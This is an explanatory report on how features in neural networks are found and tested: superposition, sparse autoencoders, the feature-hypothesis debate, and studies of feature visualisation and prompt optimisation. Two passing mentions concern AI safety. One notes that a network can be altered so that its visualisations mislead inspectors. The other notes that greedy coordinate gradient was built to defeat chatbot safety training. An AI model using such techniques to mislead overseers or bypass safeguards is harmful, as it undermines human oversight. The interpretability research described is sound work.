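# How features are found and tested in neural networks: backward, parallel and forward analysis

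## What it means to say that a network has a feature

A feature is a property of the input that some part of a neural network represents, such as a curve at a particular angle in a photograph, the head of a dog, or a passage in Arabic. The network learns its features during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs its task well. Because no one programs the features in, and they are hard to see in the weights, researchers have to look for them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Many of its results claim that a particular part of a network represents a particular property, and such a claim can look convincing and still be wrong. For example, a part that becomes active on every picture of a dog may be responding to fur rather than to dogs.

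### Units and activations

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and the basic element of a layer is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with weights w and bias b therefore turns an input vector x into

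a = ReLU(w · x + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation. Researchers say that a neuron is active, or fires, when its activation is clearly above zero.

Networks for images often use convolutional layers, which apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. The full set of copies is called a channel. Language models use the transformer architecture. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The neurons are in the MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

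A researcher can also study a combination of neurons. If h is the list of all activations in a layer and d is a list of the same length, the dot product d · h measures how far the state of the layer points in the direction d. A single neuron is the special case where d has a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere. In this report, a *unit* is a neuron, a channel, a direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). A feature is the property that someone claims a unit represents, and it remains a hypothesised feature until someone tests the claim.

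The literature uses these words more loosely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image classifier called InceptionV1, uses "feature" for a unit's output and "meaningful feature" for a unit that genuinely responds to a property that can be put into words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers now say "latent" for the units they extract by training, because "feature" has come to mean too many things.

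### Polysemantic units and superposition

The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each feature. Some neurons come close to this, but many do not. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle shape that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

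Olah and colleagues also found a case that suggests where polysemantic neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a car neuron that responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer's weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, leaving no pure car neuron. This is called superposition. The hypothesis is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

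Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though only n that are exactly at right angles. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three features then share two dimensions without error. But when two of them are present at strength 1, each of their readings is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error for rare features and more for features that often occur together.

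The calculation assumes that a layer combines features by adding them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from that company's interpretability team, breaks this assumption into two conditions. The vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and a stronger presence of a feature lengthens its vector without turning it. With directions d₁, d₂, … and strengths s₁, s₂, …, the state of the layer is

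h ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Neither condition limits a feature to a single direction. Suppose a model places midnight on Tuesday between its vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday. Chris Olah, who wrote the note, would take that as some evidence for one continuous, multidimensional feature rather than a separate feature for each day. If so, a researcher who looked along one direction would see only part of the feature.

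### From neurons to learned dictionaries, and partly back

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers first have to find the directions. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, which rules them out wherever superposition occurs. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not have this limit. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study, and in its common form it computes

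f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre.

Here h is a vector of activations from the model, and f is a much longer vector whose entries are the latents. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises the difference between the reconstruction ĥ and the original h, and it penalises large values in f so that only a few latents are active on any one input. A transcoder has a similar form, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents approximate what the layer computes. A cross-layer transcoder does the same across several layers.

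These dictionaries became the usual units for language models during 2023 and 2024. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, attribute the change largely to automated tests of interpretability, in which learned latents scored better than single neurons. But a dictionary only approximates the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the real activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but one so big that it had a latent for every example in the data would explain nothing.

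Two results from 2026 make the case against neurons look weaker. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They looked for the smallest set of units that must keep their real activations for the model to still prefer the right verb when all other units are held at their averages. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which made neurons comparable to SAE latents on this test. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons before that mixing made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think the likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line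 up with neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the latents of 13 published transcoders and found that many latents were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of several models, these copies accounted for around half or more of all latent activity. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but over their whole range they responded to a noticeably more mixed set of inputs. Latents were also much better at capturing narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best predicted the phrase, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained it. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for latents and in almost none for neurons. Whether to use neurons or latents as the unit of analysis is therefore still an open question.

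### The dispute over whether features exist

Olah and colleagues call features "the fundamental unit of neural networks". They claim that features correspond to directions and that people can understand them with enough effort. They present this claim as deliberately speculative and base it on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. From that work, they concluded that the typical neuron has an intelligible meaning or, if it doesn't, that some other direction in the layer does.

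Some sceptics doubt that units detect what their labels suggest. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which image models recognised elephants by their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A unit that seems to detect fish might therefore be detecting fingers. Olah and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and add that the argument suffers from a lack of words for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The elephant experiments tested the final decision of a whole network, so some units inside it may still respond to shape. Ordinary photographs of elephants can't show whether a particular unit responds to shape or texture, because they contain both. Testing this requires images that show an elephant's shape without its texture, or the texture without the shape.

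Another objection is that many detectors are real but do not add up to the whole network. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything that way. He considered the weak hypothesis well supported but rejected the strong one, especially when combined with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation.

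Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives several reasons. No fact about the world fixes how finely to divide concepts, such as whether "greyhound" is a separate concept from "dog". A dictionary can also divide too finely. If a model stores three colours and three shapes separately, six directions describe it, but a large enough SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and so hide the fact that the model stores colour and shape separately. Some internal variables may have no counterpart in the input, like the counter in a program's loop. Some knowledge may also have no single direction that represents it. A network that plays chess could move its knights correctly through many overlapping habits, without any unit that represents the rule. Smith takes this last point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that explicit inner representations can't explain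 everything, since something has to use them.

The two sides interpret the gaps in the dictionaries differently. In the Anthropic notes, Olah points out that an SAE with 13 million features had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude, the company's language model, could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. He infers that at least a hundred times as many features remain, most of them perhaps too rare for any present method to find. In Smith's view, this inference holds only if the model must have an explicit feature for each thing it knows. If the strong hypothesis is true, sufficiently large SAEs should settle on one stable set of features, but Smith wrote in 2024 that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

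In a later review of his own post, Smith went further and thought "is wrong" would have been a better title. He still found the hypothesis more defensible without the requirement that features have human-readable meanings. Sharkey and colleagues also report studies in which the strong hypothesis fails for particular models. The evidence now tends to support Smith's view of whole networks, but it does little to challenge the existence of individual features, and a claim about one unit can be tested on its own.

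### The five parts of a feature claim

Calling a unit a dog-head detector makes several claims at once. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In* by the same group later in 2020, distinguishes four: causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality means that the dog's head itself activates the unit, rather than something that often appears with dogs in photographs, such as a lawn or a leash. The claim is false if the unit stays active after someone erases the head but not after they erase the lawn.

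Generality means that the unit responds across the variants its label covers, such as different breeds, angles and lighting for dog heads. How much generality a claim needs depends on its wording. InceptionV1 has some units for left-facing dog heads, others for right-facing ones, and later units that respond to both. A unit that responds only to left-facing heads would be general enough to count as a detector of left-facing dog heads, but not of dog heads in general.

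Purity means that nothing unrelated to the label activates the unit. The cat-and-car neuron could pass every test for causality and generality with cat faces and still not be pure. Purity is also the hardest part to establish, because it depends on all the inputs that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues did not rule out a rare second cause of activation even for their curve detectors, the units they examined most closely.

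A unit belongs to a family when sibling units detect related properties. For example, the units in a set of curve detectors can each detect a different range of orientations and together cover the full circle. A unit without siblings can still be a good detector, but siblings make it less likely that an explanation fits by coincidence, because it has to fit all of them.

The fifth part is use, which means that later computation depends on the unit. Olah and colleagues counted use as evidence for curve detectors, because the next layers combine them to detect circles and spirals. Smith goes further and holds, after Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) include use in the definition: a network has a feature only if it extracts a characteristic of the input and that characteristic then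 influences the output. They prove that, in networks with ReLU neurons, a separate direction in the activations is necessary for this but not sufficient. Even if two kinds of input are perfectly separable in one layer, a later layer whose weights are all zero will send both to the same point. A unit can therefore pass every test of what activates it and still have no effect on the output. Treating use as a separate part lets researchers say that the network doesn't use such a unit without denying that the unit detects something.

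Two measurements bear on purity and generality without settling them. The Anthropic notes define specificity as the chance that the property is present when the unit is active, and sensitivity as the chance that the unit is active when the property is present:

specificity = P(property | unit active), sensitivity = P(unit active | property).

Statisticians would call the former quantity precision and use "specificity" for something else. Both quantities depend on the data. In a collection where dogs and lawns always appear together, a perfect lawn detector scores 100% on both as a dog detector.

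### Three directions of looking

Tests of a feature claim fall into three types, depending on their direction from the unit, called backward, parallel and forward analysis here. The field has no standard names for them, and papers more often use the terms "upstream" and "downstream", or "input-centric" and "output-centric".

*Backward analysis* works from the unit towards the input to find what makes the unit active. A researcher can collect existing inputs that excite the unit, synthesise new ones, build inputs that vary one property at a time, or trace an activation to the earlier units that produced it. These methods mainly provide evidence about causality, generality and purity.

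*Parallel analysis* compares the unit with others in the same layer or with units in another network. It is the natural way to look for a family of related units, and it can show that two units with different labels do almost the same thing.

*Forward analysis* studies how the unit affects later computation and the output, to test whether the network uses the feature. The main methods are ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and steering, which raises or lowers the activation to change what the model does.

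Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a unit may give the causes of its activation or the consequences, and preferably gives both. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites an early study of language models that gave both. In that study, Geva and colleagues (2021) described MLP neurons as detecting patterns in text and promoting particular words in the output.

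The names are easy to confuse with two procedures that every neural network undergoes, the forward pass and backpropagation. In a forward pass, a computer calculates the activations layer by layer from the input to the output. In backpropagation, it works back through the layers from the output to calculate gradients, the rates at which the result would change with small changes in each weight or activation. Researchers can use either procedure in any of the three kinds of analysis. For example, collecting the inputs that excite a unit is backward analysis but needs only forward passes. Estimating how strongly the output depends on a unit is forward analysis, but researchers often do it by backpropagation.

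### A worked example with two units

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how the three directions differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units:

A = ReLU(x₁ − 0.2)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is y = 3B. Suppose that the available data consist of three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

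Units A and B both activate most strongly on the example (1, 1), so a natural hypothesis is that each detects when both inputs are high. The correlation between their activations, about 0.93 over the three examples, supports this hypothesis.

The constructed input (1, 0) refutes it. Unit A still has an activation of 0.8 on this input, while B drops to 0, so A does not need x₂ to activate. This could not be learned from the data, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example.

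The gradient supports the same conclusion. Where A is active, its gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 0), so only changes in x₁ affect it. Where B is active, its gradient is (1, 1), so changes in either input affect it equally. The gradient does not reveal the thresholds, however. Varying the inputs over a wider range shows that A starts to respond at 0.2, and B only when the inputs add up to more than 1.

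For parallel analysis, the researcher can compare the weights directly. The input weights are (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the units overlap but are far from identical. Unlike the correlation, the cosine does not depend on the data. Adding (1, 0) to the three examples lowers the correlation to about 0.55 but leaves the cosine at 0.71.

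All these measurements show what A and B respond to, but not which unit affects the output. Ablation tests this by setting each unit to zero. At (1, 1), ablating A leaves y at 3, while ablating B reduces y from 3 to 0. Unit A detects x₁ cleanly, but the network never uses it. Ablation doesn't show what B detects, however, and its result depends on the input. At (1, 0), B is already zero, so ablating it changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that input would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither unit.

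## Inputs synthesised to excite a unit

The input (1, 0) separated units A and B in the small network above, but the available data did not contain it. Feature visualisation builds an input, which the data may lack, that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. A researcher then looks at the result to form a hypothesis about what the unit detects. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and researchers have mostly used it on networks for images.

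### Following the gradient

The procedure usually starts from an image of random noise, x. A forward pass gives the unit's activation on that image, a(x), and backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel. The program changes the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient and repeats:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. Unlike training, this procedure changes the input and keeps the network's weights fixed.

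The procedure can give different results for units A and B, even though their strongest examples in the data are the same. Suppose that inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the starting point is (0.6, 0.5), and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient. With the gradients calculated earlier, optimising A raises x₁ to its limit in four steps and leaves x₂ at 0.5, while optimising B raises both x₁ and x₂ to 1.

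The 0.5 in x₂ is left over from the starting point and gives no information about unit A. Similarly, parts of an image that don't affect a unit keep much of their initial noise. The starting point can also stop the procedure. At (0.3, 0.4), unit B is inactive and its gradient is zero, so the input doesn't change. Following the gradient of the weighted sum before the ReLU avoids this.

A researcher also has to choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the options for InceptionV1: a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a direction in a layer, or one of the classes the network can assign to an image. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Maximising a class's logit gave better images than maximising its probability. The easiest way to raise the probability of one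 class is often to lower the scores of the others, which need not make the image look more like that class.

The same article reports that random directions in a layer often produce images that seem meaningful, though less often than single neurons do. A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence that the chosen direction is a natural unit of the network.

### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

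Following the gradient without any constraint usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a network to make a large mistake. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

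Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to understand the patterns fully, but attributed an important part of them to the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. During backpropagation, these layers send more of the gradient to some pixels than to others, in a checkerboard pattern, and the optimisation adds that pattern to the image.

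The number of pixels also helps to explain why faint noise can be so effective. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one value by 1 changes the activation by 0.001. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5, although the change to each pixel is almost invisible.

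### What each constraint repairs

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), called a regularisation term, from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is 19,800 for a 100 × 100 checkerboard of zeros and ones, but 100 for a picture of the same size with one black half and one white half. The penalty therefore suppresses noise, but it also suppresses real edges and fine textures, which may be what the unit detects.

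*Random transformations* remove patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. Before each step, the program slightly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, so the image has to activate the unit under many small changes. A checkerboard that lines up with the network's grid no longer does so after moving one pixel, but a shifted eye still looks like an eye. At each of 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization*, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

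*Frequency-space parameterisation* corrects the direction of the steps. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to alternations between neighbouring pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the slow waves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, scaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours. A step of a given size then changes the coarse structure more and the fine structure less. The possible images and their activations stay the same, so the best image does too, but the program may reach a different local maximum. The researchers couldn't tell whether the change only sped up the optimisation or also led it to other maxima.

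*Learned image priors* make the result look more or less like a photograph by limiting the search to images that a separate network G can produce. G, which has been trained to generate images, turns a short code z into an image, and the program looks for the code that maximises a(G(z)). But the generator also supplies much of the content. If the image shows a dog on grass, the grass may be there because the unit responds to it or because the generator has learned that dogs stand on grass.

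One image shows only one way to activate a unit. To show others, the program optimises several images together and adds a *diversity term* that favours differences between them. For each image, it records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, which captures the image's style. It then subtracts the cosine similarity between these records from the objective for every pair of images.

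A single image optimised to excite one InceptionV1 unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Adding a diversity term, which rewards differences between images, produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was a better hypothesis. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Diverse images can also reveal that a unit is polysemantic, such as one whose images showed cats, foxes and cars. However, the diversity term can mislead, because rewarding differences can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

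These constraints vary in strength. Without any, the program can separate the cause of an activation from what usually accompanies it, but it produces noise. Very strong constraints lead it to produce near-photographs, which again include the things that usually accompany the cause.

### The case for optimisation

The main argument for the method is that it can separate what causes a unit to activate from what only correlates with its activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of baseballs, but whose optimised image shows stripes. The stitching on a baseball forms stripes, so the unit could be responding to either the ball or the stripes in the photographs. Optimisation changes the image to raise the activation, so the absence of a ball suggests that stripes are enough and that the unit is not a baseball detector.

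This is causal evidence that something in the synthesised image is sufficient for a high activation there. It doesn't show that stripes cause the activation in photographs of baseballs, where colour or curvature could also contribute. The argument also assumes that people can interpret the image correctly, and for several years no one tested this for units inside a network.

### Whether people can predict activations from the images

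Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test, on InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one of those that activated a channel most and one of those that activated it least, and had to say which was which. As a guide, they also saw nine images synthesised to excite the channel and nine synthesised to suppress it. In a comparison condition, photographs with extreme activations replaced the synthetic images.

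In the first experiment, ten participants were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without a guide, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with the same set-up, 23 participants were right in 72% of trials with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one exciting image as a guide, the gap was smaller, at about 65% against 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for being interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

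The synthetic images were therefore informative, but photographs were more useful for this task. Borowski and colleagues saw this as evidence against the claim that synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to, at least for natural inputs. However, their task could not separate the features that cause a unit to respond from those that only correlate with its response. Someone who wrongly believed that the stripe unit detects baseballs would still correctly choose the photograph of a baseball. Any association that holds in photographs helps with the task, and people can learn those associations directly from a set of photographs.

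In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a square of 90 × 90 pixels. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dog heads should pick the copy in which the head is still visible.

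The study used 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials. Each worker saw one kind of guide: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or nothing. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other guides, and 60% with none. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better. Simple rules that ignored the guides were right about 63% of the time. One was to choose the copy that left the main object visible, and another was to choose the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

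The synthetic images did not outperform the photographs here, though they should have if optimisation isolates causes in a form that people can use. This result is hard to reconcile with strong versions of the causal claim. It is weaker evidence against the stripe example, because a large square that covers a baseball also covers its stitching. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size limit the precision of the test. The images could also contain the right information in a form that people can't interpret. Both studies tested the 2017 method on one network, so their results may not apply to later methods.

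### Whether the network processes the images like photographs

The method can also be tested without human participants. If a synthetic image shows what a network responds to in photographs of cats, the network should process it somewhat like a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They synthesised images for units in the last layer, where each unit represents a known class, and recorded the activations in every earlier layer. For each of these layers, they then measured how similar the units' ranking by activation was for the synthetic image and for photographs of the same class.

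On the scaled similarity score, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, photographs of cats were about as different from the synthetic cat as from photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

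Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in low-level features is harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours or no background and still show the right object. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a synthetic image of a cat should have something in common with real cats. They concluded that the images do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommended using them to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. The check covered only last-layer units, so it does not show how well the method works for a curve or texture unit, whose image passes through fewer layers. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images barely changes.

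A theoretical result by Geirhos and colleagues explains why better optimisation cannot make the method reliable in general. A perfect visualisation of a unit would give an image that produces its highest activation, an image that produces its lowest, and both values. Someone who knows only this can guess that any other image's activation is halfway between the two, and will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. For any function a neural network can compute, another network has the same two extremes but differs enough on other images to rule out a smaller guaranteed error.

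For example, unit A computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.2), and a different version could compute (8/3) · ReLU(x₁ − 0.7). Both are 0 at (0, 0) and reach their maximum of 0.8 at (1, 1), so a perfect visualisation could return the same pair of inputs for both. But at x₁ = 0.7, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so we can't determine from the visualisation even whether an activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this weaker question has no guaranteed answer either. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example if the function is a straight line with a single input, since two points determine a line.

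The theorem concerns the worst case, and units in trained networks may be far more regular. The 82% accuracy in the earlier experiment shows that the images can be useful without a guarantee. But that experiment used photographs from the two ends of the activation range, where knowing the extremes helps most. There is much less reason to rely on a unit's visualisation to predict how it responds to moderately activating inputs.

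### Making synthetic images more like natural ones

Newer methods try to close the gap with photographs. *VITAL* (2025) optimises an image until its activations resemble those of 50 reference images. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate the unit most, with no two from the same photograph. In each layer, the program sorts each channel's activations by size across the image, does the same for the references, and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. This matches the distribution of activations without copying the position of anything in the references.

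The images are much easier to recognise. *VITAL* tested this for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP identified the intended class for 66.6% of the VITAL images and 69.1% of real photographs, but only 12.9% of images from MACO, an earlier method that optimises in frequency space. Two user studies also favoured VITAL. The results were weaker for units inside the network, where participants reported low confidence. A VITAL image activated such a unit more strongly than one of the unit's 50 strongest photographs in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO. MACO's images were therefore often not the strongest inputs available, although synthesised images are supposed to be.

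The references also influence what the image shows. When they did not match the class or activate the unit, the images lost coherence. Corrupting some of the references cut CLIP's accuracy to as little as 47%. If the references for a unit all contain lawns, a lawn may appear in the result whether or not the unit responds to it. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this risk by weighting activations according to their estimated contribution to the unit. In an image of the mushroom class "agaric", the same weighting faded the background and emphasised the cap and the colour of the spores. *VITAL* describes this as a trade-off, because people recognise a whole mushroom more easily but the reduced image may be closer to what the network uses.

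Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the underlying mistake is looking for a single best image. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), in which the penalty is a crude, handmade model of natural images. In high dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For example, the most probable point of a standard normal distribution with 150,528 dimensions is its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 388 units from it.

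They propose sampling many images from a modified distribution instead. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

where β grows with the required activation. At β = 0, the samples are ordinary images. At β = 1, an image with activation 2 gets e², or about 7.4, times as much extra weight as one with activation 0. To draw samples, they use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step they push the image towards a higher activation.

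They tested the method on 100 latents from a transcoder trained on DINOv3, a vision model. Four people and two AI models looked at four generated images per latent, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people rated the method's images 2.92 on average, compared with 1.92 for images from MACO and 1.95 for images from a method that searches for text prompts to guide a diffusion model. The raters' descriptions of the method's images also agreed slightly more with one another.

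This small study measured how clear the images were, but did not check whether the descriptions predicted when a latent would be active. A clear image can still suggest the wrong feature. Zhou and colleagues also warn that using a model of natural images biases the results towards plausible pictures and can miss unnatural inputs that matter to the network. Their approach defines the compromise between activation and realism more clearly, but loses some of the freedom that made the stripe example informative.

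### The strongest image and the clearest image

When a method produces several images, the researcher must choose which to show. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that the image with the highest activation is not always the most recognisable. They studied a model that predicts human brain activity from video and treated the predicted activity of a brain region as the "unit", so they could compare the images with what neuroscientists already know about each region. The images for areas along the early visual pathway progressed from small edges to larger curves. Those for an area that responds to motion showed streaks, and those for the fusiform face area showed facial features. The images for an area that responds to places showed only straight lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes.

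They ran the optimisation five times for each region. For the face area, the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face, so they recommend comparing several runs by eye. But a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one. Showing all the runs avoids this bias.

The strongest synthesised images can also produce activations far outside the natural range. The optimised face image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 from a photograph of a face, although only one photograph was compared. A colour version reached 0.343, but fine tinted noise covered the face. A reader could not tell from the two scores alone that one image contained a cleaner face.

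### Sparse autoencoder latents in an image generator

Some failures of feature visualisation may come from the choice of unit. If a channel is polysemantic, even a perfect optimiser may return a mixture of features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generation model, by visualising both the channels of one layer and the latents of an SAE trained on that layer.

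Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing noise from a compressed code in many steps. A unit can behave differently at different steps, so the researchers picked the steps at which each unit was most often among the most active. They then optimised the compressed code to excite the unit and decoded the result into a picture. They started from an image generated with the chosen unit turned up, because every run that started from random noise ended in noise.

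The channels gave muddled images, such as mixtures of fur, eyes, paws and feathers. Several SAE latents gave consistent images of things like roses, cables or human figures. The most interesting was latent 9984, which produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every step tested and from every random starting point. The existing images that activated it shared a composition along that diagonal but no object or texture, so a person looking at them could easily have missed the pattern. The synthetic images suggested that the latent responds to the diagonal, and the existing images then supported this hypothesis.

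The starting image probably did not supply the pattern. Although it came from the same latent, the images made by turning up latent 9984 showed no consistent diagonal. The evidence is qualitative and comes from one layer of one model. The latent's activation reached 7 to 10.6 in the synthetic images, compared with 3 to 4 in normal operation, so these images don't show how it responds to weaker diagonals. They suggest that choosing a better unit can make visualisation more useful without changing the objective.

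### Optimising text

In language models, the difficulty is that tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can't change one slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. The model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and a program can follow the activation's gradient with respect to that vector. But this usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can remove most of the gain in activation. Zhou and colleagues argue that discreteness helps elsewhere, by giving researchers natural anchors for concepts, which images lack.

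Prompt optimisation uses the gradient only as a guide to which tokens to swap. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to e. The estimated effect of the swap is

Δa ≈ g · (e′ − e)

For example, with g = (2, −1) and e = (0.5, 0.5), swapping in a token at (1, 0.5) should raise the activation by 1, and one at (0.5, 0) should raise it by 0.5. These estimates are rough because a swap is a large change, so the program runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed to find prompts that defeat the safety training of chatbots, works this way.

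Without a constraint, the search tends to produce strings of unrelated tokens, which are the textual counterpart of noisy images. Small shifts and rotations don't help, because text has no equivalent. A more suitable constraint is fluency. The program can maximise

a(t) + λ · (1/n) log P(t)

where t is a text of n tokens and P(t) is the probability that a language model assigns to it. A large λ gives ordinary sentences with modest activations, and a small λ gives stronger activations with less readable text. Running the search at several values of λ produces a series of prompts from ordinary to extreme, and a word or theme that persists through the series is a good candidate for what the unit detects.

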